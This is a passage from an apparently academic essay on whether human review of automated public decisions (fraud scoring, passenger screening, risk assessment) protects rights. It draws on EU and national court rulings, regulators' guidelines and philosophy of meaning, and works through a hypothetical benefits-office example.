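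On this account, the reasons that a system tracks can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than those of the person operating it. The two conditions do not determine which reasons are relevant. That is a moral question, and a ministry that cares most about fraud may answer it differently from a claimants' association. Control also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, and is culpable because of that control. By the same logic, a minister who deliberately used the tool to frighten off people with valid claims would have it under control while violating their rights.

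Neither condition requires a person to look at each case, so a solely automated refusal, which Article 22 restricts, could in principle satisfy both. If a caseworker signed the refusal after a real but badly informed look at the file, it might fall outside Article 22 and satisfy neither condition. Tracking and tracing therefore support the weak version of the claim. They offer little to someone who holds the strong version for reasons of dignity, because that person objects to the absence of a human judge.

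### Is human control necessary, or enough?

Human control is not sufficient to protect rights, and few defenders of the claim would say that it is. People violated rights long before they had computers, and the ECHR dates from 1950, when officials made practically every decision it applied to. It is harder to establish whether human control is necessary.

Taken literally, the strong version is too broad. The tool in the example leaves 9,500 claims unflagged, of which 9,440 are honest. If the office pays all the unflagged claims automatically, nobody has judged those claimants, yet it is difficult to name a right that the office has violated. A defender can reply that the claim covers only decisions that go against people, which was the European Commission's position on bank loans in 1992.

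Suppose a much better tool flagged 190 of the 200 fraudulent claims and only one honest one, and the office refused all 191 automatically. It would wrong far fewer people than an office whose caseworkers confirm most of the present tool's flags. Error correction would then give little reason to have a person review every claim before it is refused, although the one honest claimant would still need someone who could correct the mistake afterwards. The people who chose the tool could bear responsibility. That leaves dignity and individual justice as the case for the strong version, and those who find these arguments unconvincing have no good reason to accept it. The weak version is much easier to defend, because if nobody understood the tool or could stop it, the office could not ensure that it stayed accurate when the law or the population of claimants changed.

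People may also be unable to provide the control that the claim demands. Koulu reviews decades of automation research, much of it from aviation, which found that people are generally poor at supervising automated systems. As Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983, this is partly because designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, typically monitoring and emergency takeover, which people do badly. Koulu infers that European policy-makers either held false beliefs about human control or wanted it for another purpose, such as making decisions appear legitimate. That purpose resembles Davidovic's institutional stability. However, Koulu's evidence is the wording of policy documents, which cannot show what their drafters privately believed.

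### The reviewer who takes the blame

A nominal reviewer can make matters worse. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose argument Koulu summarises, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The human absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Official explanations of both stressed human error, although the design of the system and the way people had to interact with it also contributed. The law can encourage such blame. On her account, aviation certification standards recognise only mechanical failure on the machine's side, so when pilot and automation share control, any other fault is attributed to the pilot.

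A caseworker with a few minutes per flag and no information about the error rate is in a similar position. If a newspaper finds that the office refused 360 honest people, the office can point to the signature on each refusal. This is a serious problem for the responsibility argument, because a reviewer ensures that someone answers for the decision, but that person may have been unable to prevent the harm. The European Group on Ethics saw the danger in 2018, when it asked whether people would become crumple zones "inserted just to absorb liability". A token reviewer never satisfied the argument, which always required real control, but an institution that wants to avoid blame will find it cheaper to hire one.

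*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a related temptation in public relations, which is to make a system look safe by mentioning a human without showing what difference the human makes. It compares this practice to "greenwashing" and mainly criticises the phrase "human in the loop". Early remote-controlled machines had a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a human operator who sent instructions back to the machine. A system that recommends decisions usually has no such return path. The phrase also blurs the difference between keeping people informed and giving them control, since someone "in the loop" about a friend's plans does not decide them.

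They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence for it. That is a useful test for the benefits office, which could count how many honest claimants its reviewers save. The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is. It relies on other research for evidence that adding a human may not help, including a review of over a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Failing the test is not conclusive, because a human reviewer could still be worth having for the sake of dignity or individual justice even if measured accuracy does not improve. But an office that defends its reviewers on those grounds should not advertise them as a safeguard against errors.

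### Control by institutions

Many of these objections concern a single reviewer at the end of the process. One reply is that control belongs to institutions. In the weapons debate, some scholars insist a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think commanders keep control by following proper targeting procedures in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with the second group. They argue that control does not require someone to be close to the outcome in time or space, but that procedures achieve little if the commanders following them do not understand the weapon. Training and the design of roles are therefore part of control.

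Corrêa and colleagues reach a similar position by analysing the AI Act. They accept that oversight could make decisions fairer by reducing bias, giving victims someone to hold liable and making room for empathy, but conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. The provider chooses the technical oversight measures, often without knowing where or on whom the deployer will use the system, and the Act does not require the two to work together beforehand. It also contains little on oversight by the organisation as a whole, which places a heavy burden on the staff who watch the system, "the last and weakest link". Explanations of the output may not help these staff either, because people tend to take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Corrêa and colleagues propose that deployers define and test the oversight tasks before assigning them to anyone.

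An institution, unlike a caseworker, can measure how many flags are wrong, check whether they fall mostly on one ethnic minority, and change the threshold or stop using the tool. It can also protect staff who override flags, a protection the Polish employment advisors lacked. Responsibility then lies closer to the people who can prevent harm, which answers much of Elish's objection.

Institutional control is poor at helping a particular person in time. The office may notice in its annual figures that the tool flags seasonal workers too often, and correct it for the following year. But a seasonal worker whose benefit stops in March needs somebody who can read her payslips and restart the payments before her rent is due.

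## The first tests of review from regulators and courts, 2016 to 2022

The GDPR does not set out what a person reviewing an automated decision has to do. The EU's national data protection regulators proposed an answer in guidelines they completed in February 2018. Between 2016 and 2022, courts in Europe and the United States also ruled on cases in which officials or judges had acted on a computer's output. Most of these courts were deciding whether a system respected privacy, fair procedure or the right to go to court, rather than applying Article 22 of the GDPR. Their answers often depended on what the people using the system could check.

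### The regulators' test

The Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint body at the time, wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". It considered decisions solely automated if an employee routinely applied automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Oversight had to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

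The requirement that a reviewer have authority and competence fits the authority reading, while the requirement to consider all the relevant data fits the own-judgment reading. One of the Working Party's examples also fits the own-judgment reading. In it, a system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and the decision is not solely automated if a person reviews that recommendation and takes account of other factors in making the final decision. Even a senior caseworker who looked only at the system's flag would fail this test.

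The guidelines do not rank the two conditions or explain what happens when an office meets only one. Suppose a trainee studies every document in a file, but only a supervisor, who always follows the flag, has the authority to clear the claim. This is surely token review, because the trainee's work never affects the result, but a regulator would have to rely on the words "actual influence" to say so. The guidelines also state the two conditions less strictly than the general requirement. Oversight "must" be meaningful, but the reviewer only "should" have authority and "should" consider the data.

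Another example in the same guidelines sets a lower standard. The Working Party contrasts a loan that an algorithm grants or refuses by itself with one where a human decides "based on a profile produced by purely automated means". It treats only the first as solely automated, although the human in the second may have considered nothing except the profile. A bank could cite this example against a regulator that relies on the one about other factors.

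The test does not require the reviewer to give reasons. The Working Party expects an organisation that relies on a credit score to be able to explain the score to the customer, even if an outside agency calculated it, but it discusses this duty under solely automated decisions. For other decisions, giving the same information about the system's logic is only "good practice", although the organisation must still tell people enough to make the processing fair. An office that adds a genuine reviewer may therefore owe the claimant less explanation than before.

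Whether the reviewer must hear from the claimant also matters. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the October 2017 draft, the review should be a thorough assessment that includes any additional information the person provides. The seasonal worker's payslips are one example. If "all the relevant data" means only what is already in the file, a conscientious caseworker could satisfy the test without considering the payslips, and still refuse her.

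### Following an alert from another authority

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided a case involving a similar problem in 2006, before anyone used machine learning at borders. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the Court's judges, begins with this case. Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because the Schengen Information System, a database that border authorities share, contained alerts about them that German authorities had entered without giving reasons.

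Under EU law, Spain could exclude the spouse of an EU citizen only if that person posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. The Court held that Spanish officials had to verify this before refusing, and that Germany had to supply the information they needed. The Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling to the Court, warned that adopting an alert automatically would delegate the decision to the authority that issued it. If the alert was unlawful, each refusal based on it would be a new violation.

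The Spanish officials were in much the same position as a caseworker with an unexplained flag. They had full authority to admit the two Algerians but no information for judging whether to do so. The Court did not treat their authority as enough, and it made the people who had produced the alert responsible for part of the remedy.

### Re-examination "by non-automated means"

The Court's later cases concern tools that screen whole populations. Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with names, itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage information and general remarks. The EU negotiated an agreement to send these records to Canada, whose authorities would compare them with databases and with models of suspicious travel. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the CJEU examined whether the agreement was compatible with the Charter.

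The Court accepted that screening could serve public security. It noted that about 28 million people had flown between the EU and Canada in the year to March 2015, and that the processing had enabled 178 arrests, among other results (paragraph 152). That is about one arrest for every 157,000 travellers. But the Court also found that because the analyses used unverified data and pre-established models, they "necessarily present some margin of error" (paragraph 169), which appeared to be significant (paragraph 170).

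The agreement already barred Canada from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that significantly harmed a passenger. In paragraph 173 the Court drew a more specific duty from this clause. A person must individually re-examine any positive result "by non-automated means" before the authorities take a measure against the passenger. The Court required this review so that errors would be corrected, and did not mention dignity at this point.

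The Court added that a measure may not rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result, but it did not explain "decisively". The word might suggest a stricter rule than Article 22, one that would cover an officer who glances at the record and then lets the match decide. Grammatically, though, the phrase forbids only measures that rest both solely and decisively on the automated result.

In addition to re-examination, the Court said in paragraph 172 that the models should be specific and reliable enough to identify people who might be under "reasonable suspicion", and that they should not discriminate. The databases should be reliable and up to date. Under paragraph 174, the EU and Canada should use statistics and research to check the models and databases when they jointly reviewed the agreement. The Court thus expected somebody to examine the tool as well as the individual matches.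 It found several other provisions incompatible with the Charter, so the EU could not conclude the agreement in that form.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) applied the same idea to phone and internet records. French and Belgian laws had required providers to keep data on everyone's communications, and French law also required them to run automated analyses to detect possible terrorist threats. As Biltgen summarises the judgment, the Court considered such an analysis a particularly serious interference with privacy, data protection and freedom of expression. A state may order one only for a strictly limited time, and only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable (paragraphs 174 to 177).

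Human control operates at two levels here. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the decision to run the analysis. A person must also re-examine each positive result before the authorities act on it, and the state must regularly re-examine the models and databases (paragraphs 176 to 182). The officer who examines a match therefore does not have to judge whether mass screening is justified, a question that a single file contains no evidence about.

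However, "non-automated" only means that a person does the review, so an officer who spends ten seconds on a match has met the requirement. Neither ruling specified what the officer should look for or how strong the case against a passenger had to be.

### The passenger data judgment of 2022

The Court gave much fuller answers in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. It concerned the EU's own PNR Directive of 2016, under which a passenger information unit in each member state screens air travellers. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the Directive, but only on a strict interpretation that left much to human reviewers.

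Screening has two steps (paragraph 177). Software first compares the records with databases or with criteria fixed in advance, and a positive result is called a "hit". An agent of the unit then reviews each hit individually to see whether the police or another authority needs to act. If so, the unit passes the data to that authority, which makes its own decision. The authority may not base a decision that significantly harms someone solely on the automated result (paragraph 179). It must also take the agent's conclusion into account and, where appropriate, prefer it to the automated result (paragraph 208).

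Under paragraph 204, the unit must not pass on a hit if the review finds nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if there is reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. An agent can therefore reject a hit simply because nothing supports it. In Poland's employment services, by contrast, some managers discouraged advisors from overriding a category. If the benefits office adopted the Court's rule, a caseworker who found nothing suspicious in a file apart from the flag would have to clear the claim.

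States must also give reviewers "objective review criteria" (paragraph 206) to help them check whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The Court linked this duty to the large number of wrong hits. It also wanted uniform practice within each unit (paragraph 205), because otherwise the police might look into a traveller or not depending on which agent was on duty. The units need enough staff and equipment (paragraph 180) and must keep records of each review (paragraph 207).

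This differs from the own-judgment reading because the agent examines an individual case but must apply common criteria, and is not free to reach whatever conclusion seems right. Very detailed criteria would turn the review into a second set of rules, applied by hand. The review would then miss whatever the rule-makers had not foreseen, which is the main reason for having a person look at individual cases. Vague criteria would leave room for prejudice and habit. The Court required clear and precise criteria but did not say how much discretion they should leave.

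### Five wrong hits out of six

In paragraph 106, the Court said that individual review in 2018 and 2019 showed the automated hits were incorrect for "at least five out of six individuals identified". The figure came from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied a report on how the Directive was working.

The agents rejected or changed at least 83% of the software's recommendations (their override rate), so they were not simply confirming its output. If the units had forwarded every hit, a great many travellers would have come to the attention of the police for no reason.

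The figure does not show how well the agents reviewed the hits. A hit counts as incorrect because an agent rejected it, and the Court cited no independent check of those rejections. Some travellers whose hits were rejected may have been dangerous, and some of those the agents passed on were probably innocent. The figure also leaves out everyone the software missed. An override rate can reveal little by itself. In the invented benefits office, if a caseworker cleared 72% of the flags by drawing lots, the override rate would equal the true share of wrong flags, but about 101 of the 360 honest claimants would lose their benefit and the office would pay about 101 of the 140 fraudulent claims.

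The Commission drew a more favourable conclusion from related numbers. According to eucrim's *Commission*, an article on the Commission's review, it argued that because the units had passed on only a small fraction of passengers' data, the system was identifying high-risk passengers without affecting honest ones. But a unit that forwarded a small fraction at random would produce the same statistic. To judge whether the units had identified the right passengers, one would need to know what the police found out about the people whose data they received.

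The Court found that wrong hits limited the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime but did not make it unsuitable (paragraph 123). Its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people (paragraph 124). In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), EDRi objected that if "some margin of error" can exceed 80%, there is no real limit on how inaccurate the software may be, as long as someone reviews the hits. It added that the Court had ignored the pressure on police to intervene and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already suspects.

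A high share of wrong hits does not by itself prove the criteria are bad. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* had itself pointed out that such errors are to be expected when the people sought are rare, which is also why most flags in the benefits office are wrong. A fixed limit of, say, one wrong hit in two might rule out almost any search for terrorists among air passengers. But EDRi is right about the incentive, because without any limit a state can keep a poor tool and hire more reviewers. The judgment also makes the legality of the whole system depend on reviewers whose accuracy nobody had shown the Court.

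### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The Directive allows units to compare passengers against "pre-determined" criteria, meaning criteria set beforehand. In paragraph 194 the Court held that "pre-determined" rules out machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review".

Paragraph 195 gives a different reason. AI is opaque, so a reviewer might be unable to understand why a program produced a hit, and individual review would then be redundant. According to EDRi's summary, the Advocate General had also said that human review can be effective only if it is possible to understand why the algorithm produced the hit.

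This does not obviously follow, because an agent might investigate a traveller thoroughly without knowing why the software picked that person, and find either good grounds for suspicion or none. A doctor can order a scan because of an unexplained test result and then rely on the scan, but the agent has no second test that settles the matter, only booking data, some databases and little time. If the reason for the hit is a one-way ticket paid for in cash, the agent can look for an innocent explanation. If the reason is unknown, a harmless record proves little, since the software may have detected something the agent cannot see, and the agent might defer to it out of caution. The agent also has to check for discrimination, which is very hard without knowing what the software took into account.

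Paragraphs 194 and 195 exclude different systems. Paragraph 194 may not cover a model that engineers train once, test and then freeze, because such a model does not change its own criteria. The reasoning in paragraph 195 still applies if nobody can explain the model's hits. A simple scoring formula that updates its weights every night would fall under paragraph 194 even if it were easy to read. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the judgment amounts to a ban on machine learning in passenger screening. On the narrowest view, it bans only systems that change without approval, but that makes most of paragraph 195 unnecessary.

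The judgment interprets one directive and does not bind a benefits office in the same way. EDRi expected it to affect other systems, such as the EU's new travel authorisation system for visitors from outside the EU, where officials will also review automated matches by hand. The concerns about redundant review and about remedies are not specific to air travel.

### Four national courts

National courts had faced the same difficulties since 2016, with quite different results. That year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The rating came from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its formula secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it.

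The court allowed judges to keep using the scores, within limits (paragraphs 98 to 100 of the ruling). A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must also carry written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders, not the individual, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.

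The duty to name independent factors resembles the Working Party's "other factors", and it gives the defendant reasons to contest on appeal. But a judge can nearly always find other factors that support a sentence, even if the score determined the outcome. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody can test that claim. The warnings depend on judges being able to allow for a tool's defects once they know about them. When the formula is secret, it is hard to see how a judge would decide in a particular case whether to give the score half as much weight or none.

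Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies, including documents on criminal risk assessment, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He found that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms and rarely cite evidence that they can. He argues that requiring oversight can therefore make a faulty tool look acceptable. This fairly describes the risk in Wisconsin, where the courts kept using the tool even though the warnings listed serious doubts about it.

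In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld an amendment to the law of 1978 that let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The original text had forbidden this for decisions that appraised behaviour. The Council upheld the amendment because of its safeguards. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot explain them without revealing legally protected secrets, it may not base a decision solely on the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data. Anyone can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

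Under the French ruling, no person has to look at a case before the decision, so scrutiny depends on review afterwards. But paragraph 71 requires the people in charge of the system to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in intelligible form, how it treated them. An authority may therefore not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, though it may use one as an aid to a human decision. The Council ruled four years before the CJEU excluded self-learning systems from passenger screening.

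In Italy, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and some received posts far from home that they had not asked for. Ruling on the dispute in decision 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted automation in principle but required the algorithm to be fully knowable. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, a chapter on how European courts interpret automated decisions, draws attention to paragraph 8.3, where the court observed that an algorithm calls for technical, computing and statistical skills as well as legal ones. The court said this did not excuse the ministry from translating the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges could read.

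The April ruling was mainly about what people must be able to know. In December 2019 the same court added that someone in the decision process must be able to check the automated decision and then confirm or reject it. This is close to the authority reading, but the earlier requirement also helps the reviewer, since an assignment is much easier to check once the ministry has put the rule into words.

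The Dutch case is closest to the benefits office. SyRI combined data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It produced risk reports, and officials decided whether to investigate. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the ECHR, because it was not transparent and verifiable enough. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so the court could not check how it worked. As Biber notes, the court also found that citizens could neither anticipate the intrusion into their private lives nor guard against it (paragraph 6.65).

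The involvement of human officials did not prevent the court from ruling against the system. The court left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, but found that the report had a significant effect on a person's private life even before anyone acted on it. In paragraph 6.46, it quoted an official advisory body's view that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system has found a link, so an administration that even "partially bases its actions" on such a system cannot properly justify them. On this view, the problem remains when a person makes the final decision, because that person has no better explanation than the machine provides.

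The four courts gave human review different roles. The Wisconsin court relied on a judge to review the case before sentencing, and gave that judge warnings about the tool instead of an explanation of it. The French court accepted fully automated decisions if the authority understood its algorithm and a person could reconsider the case afterwards. The Italian court required both an understandable rule and a person able to reject the outcome. The Dutch court set no standard for individual reviewers and struck the system down because neither citizens nor the court could verify it. The three European courts agree that an authority must be able to explain an algorithm it uses to make decisions, and the Dutch ruling suggests that this also applies when officials use the output only as a lead.

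### From an effective remedy to reasons

The CJEU linked explanation to the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. A traveller whom the police stop because of a PNR hit must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, and how the reviewers' criteria work, in order to decide whether going to court is worthwhile (paragraph 210 of the judgment). The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves before a court case. In a court case, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs work. The traveller must be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk (paragraph 211).

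These rights depend on what the reviewer did earlier. If the agent confirmed a hit without knowing what lay behind it, the judge has no grounds to examine. Any grounds the authority made up later would not be the ones on which it decided. Although these rights apply at the end of the process, they therefore require someone to have reasons near the beginning, which leads to the reasons reading. The Court did not use that term, and it also demanded resources, objective criteria and fewer wrong hits. But it excluded opaque systems because reviewers and judges would have nothing to test, however much authority they had.

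One objection is that human reasoning is opaque too, and people are often wrong about why they did something. In a well-known 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, gave reasons such as quality, and denied that position had influenced them. If the law accepts human decisions despite this, it seems unfair to reject a model because its inner workings are hard to follow. In one respect the model is easier to examine, because an auditor can run it a thousand times on the same claim with only the nationality changed, which would not work on a caseworker.

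Courts mostly test whether the stated grounds for a decision are accurate and justify the outcome. For example, "Your declared rent is twice the rent on your lease" is correct or incorrect regardless of the caseworker's mood. The objection would succeed if the law instead required a true account of what caused the decision. The law also gives no special treatment to unexplained human conclusions, so an opaque model is in the same position as an official who refuses to give reasons. German officials entered the Schengen alerts, and the Court still did not allow Spain to rely on them without reasons.

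The objection does reveal a weakness in the reasons reading. If people can sincerely give reasons that did not move them, a caseworker can do the same for a flag. Many files contain some small discrepancy, and a caseworker who expects fraud will probably find one. The refusal would then have accurate grounds that a court could test, even though the claimant might have lost her benefit only because the tool selected her file. Her neighbour may have the same discrepancy in a file that nobody opened. If the tool selects mostly members of one minority, every refusal could be well reasoned and the overall result still discriminatory.

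The Court partly anticipated this problem by requiring review criteria that also test whether the automated processing discriminates, and by letting judges examine the program as well as the grounds for a decision. An agent who sees one passenger at a time would struggle to detect discrimination. The records that units must keep of every review would be more useful, because a supervisory authority could use them to compare the people the software selected with those it passed over, if the unit also kept data on the people passed over.

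## Whether an AI output means anything before a person interprets it, 2018 to 2026

When the Hague court struck down SyRI, it also relied on a general claim about algorithms from an official body that advises the Dutch government and parliament. The court quoted the body's view, in a passage that Biber reproduces, that an algorithm "does not know and understand reality". On this view, a program might predict the outcomes of court cases fairly accurately, but it cannot give legally sound grounds for its predictions because it does not consider the merits. If so, human reviewers must find the reasons for a decision as well as catch errors, because the output itself contains no reasons.

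This view is an example of what can be called the attribution thesis. A system produces a number or a text, and this becomes a suspicion, a reason or a decision only when someone treats it as one. The act of treating it so is an attribution of meaning. The thesis has three versions, which people often run together:

- The linguistic version is that the system does not understand its output, so the output has no meaning of its own.
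- The evidential version is that a score supports no claim about anyone until somebody knows what it predicts and how often it is wrong.
- The legal version is that only a person or an institution can perform an official act, such as refusing a benefit.

Each version can be true without the others. A passer-by who read and understood a claimant's file still could not refuse the claim. A parliament could pass a law treating every score above a certain level as a refusal, even if the system understood nothing. The evidential version applies to people too, since an anonymous tip from a neighbour supports very little until somebody finds out how the neighbour knows.

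### From 0.7 to "suspected of fraud"

Suppose the tool in the benefits office scores each of the 10,000 claims between 0 and 1, and one claim scores 0.7. A formula calculated that number from the data in the claim. Several people have to make choices before the number can become a suspicion of fraud.

The supplier had to choose a target, the outcome that the tool would learn to predict. The office's records show only what officials did about fraud, and there were too few convictions to learn from. The supplier therefore chose claims that the office had later corrected by more than €500. Some of those corrections followed fraud, but others followed a typing error or a late payslip. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 70 of every 100 claims that score 0.7 will need such a correction. Suppose 28 of those 70 involve fraud and 42 an honest mistake, while the other 30 claims have nothing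 wrong with them. A claim that scores 0.7 then has a 70% chance of needing a correction and a 28% chance of involving fraud, but a caseworker who sees only the score cannot know either figure.

The scores may not be accurate probabilities. Suppliers often train such tools on equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected claims, because a tool learns little from a sample in which very few claims need correcting. If only 10% of real claims need correcting, the raw scores will be too high. Before scoring, the odds of a correction are even in the training sample but 1 to 9 in the office. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 in the training sample, so it multiplies the starting odds by 7/3. If nothing else differs, the odds in the office for a claim with that score are 7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27, a probability of 7/34, or about 21%. Unless somebody converts the score, the caseworker will see a figure more than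 three times too high.

A manager chose to flag every claim that scores 0.6 or more because that threshold flags 500 claims, and the caseworkers can handle 500 files. If the office hired more staff and lowered the threshold to 0.5, more people would come under suspicion although nothing about them or their claims had changed.

The designer of the caseworker's screen chose to label the output with a red box reading "suspected fraud". An accurate label would have been "claims like this often need correcting", because the output was a forecast about paperwork, but the designer's wording accuses a person of fraud. The office's lawyers then wrote a form on which the caseworker ticks either "suspicion confirmed" or "suspicion not confirmed (give reasons)". Neither the designer nor the lawyers had seen the claim. The tick has legal effect because a statute lets the office withhold payment on reasonable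 suspicion.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how recruitment software typically works. The software extracts information from each CV, encodes the CV and the job description as lists of numbers, and measures how similar the lists are. One common measure, cosine similarity, treats the two lists as arrows and is highest when they point in the same direction. The software then ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final decision. The recruiter will naturally take a high rank to mean that someone is suitable for the job, although the software may only have measured how closely two encoded texts resemble each other.

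### Does the system have to understand?

The best-known argument for the linguistic version is John Searle's Chinese room, from his article *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by shape and passes out the characters the rules prescribe. The people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, which also works only on the shapes of symbols, cannot by itself produce understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room, and still not understand Chinese.

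This argument should worry people who rely on human review, because the one who fails to understand in it is a human being. A caseworker who ticks "suspicion confirmed" whenever a red box appears is also following rules about shapes. If outputs get their meaning from understanding, adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that the outputs will mean anything.

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares a system of pure symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad thought that at least some symbols must be connected to the world through an ability to perceive and recognise things. This does not rule out meaning in machines, and he suggested that neural networks might provide part of the connection. But the fraud tool has no senses, and its entry for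 "household size" is connected to a household only because a claimant filled in a form.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn it. In their example, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages from statistical patterns alone. When one of the islanders writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

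Current language models give sensible answers to questions of this kind, so the octopus thought experiment has proved a poor guide to what such systems can do. Many of them also learn from images and human feedback, which the argument does not cover. The definition of meaning in terms of intention is harder to refute, since a useful answer might still have no intention behind it.

Two other writers pay more attention to the people who receive outputs. The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Artificial Communication* (2022) that algorithms can take part in communication without being intelligent. On the theory she follows, communication depends on the receiver understanding something as information, so people can learn something from an output even if no one ever had it in mind. In *Law as Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2018), the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt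 contrasts computation with law, which works through language that people can interpret and dispute. She argues that software that predicts a judgment only simulates one. Even a perfect prediction that the office will refuse a claim is not a refusal, so her argument is more useful for the legal version of the question than for the linguistic one.

### Meaning from function or use

Other philosophers think something can have meaning without an interpreter. Fred Dretske argued in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that information exists wherever one thing depends reliably on another. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. Likewise, if claims with high scores need correcting much more often than other claims, the scores carried information about the need for correction before the caseworker opened the file.

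However, a score can be mistaken in a way that tree rings cannot. Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) explains mistakes through function. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. The slap means danger because slapping has helped beavers survive by warning them of danger, so a slap without danger is a false alarm. Other beavers have to react to the slap for it to have this meaning, but they don't have to interpret it.

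The fraud tool has a comparable history, because training kept the settings that predicted corrections and discarded the rest. On this account, its scores are about corrections even if the caseworker thinks otherwise. A defender of the attribution thesis could object that a person did supply the meaning, because the supplier chose the target. That is true, but it implies that the output already had a meaning when it reached the caseworker, contrary to the linguistic version.

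In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a related argument about text. Someone who has only overheard a name can still use it to refer to the person it names because of how others have used it. A language model's sentence containing "the lease" might likewise be about the lease, even if the model does not know what a lease is.

These accounts explain how a reviewer can misread an output. A caseworker who takes the 0.7 to be a 70% chance of fraud is wrong, even if the whole office agrees, so an output can't simply mean whatever its reader takes it to mean. The AI Act's provision on interpreting outputs correctly also presupposes that a correct interpretation exists.

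The linguistic version is therefore a poor basis for human review. There are right and wrong ways to read the tool's scores, even though the tool may well understand nothing. The evidential version is much stronger and is compatible with Dretske's and Millikan's views. A score can carry information about corrections without supporting a claim by someone who does not know that it predicts corrections.

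### The letter that nobody had decided to send

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, raised the question of whether an official decision can exist if no official has reached it. The case involved a template letter, not AI.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, discussed it with both of them by phone. He believed that Pintarich had agreed to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Celantano then keyed some details into a template letter, one of "hundreds" by his account, and the system generated the letter and sent it from another location without him reading it first.

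In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The office later refused to waive the rest of the interest, and in 2016 agreed to waive only a small part of it. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already settled the matter and that the office could not decide it again.

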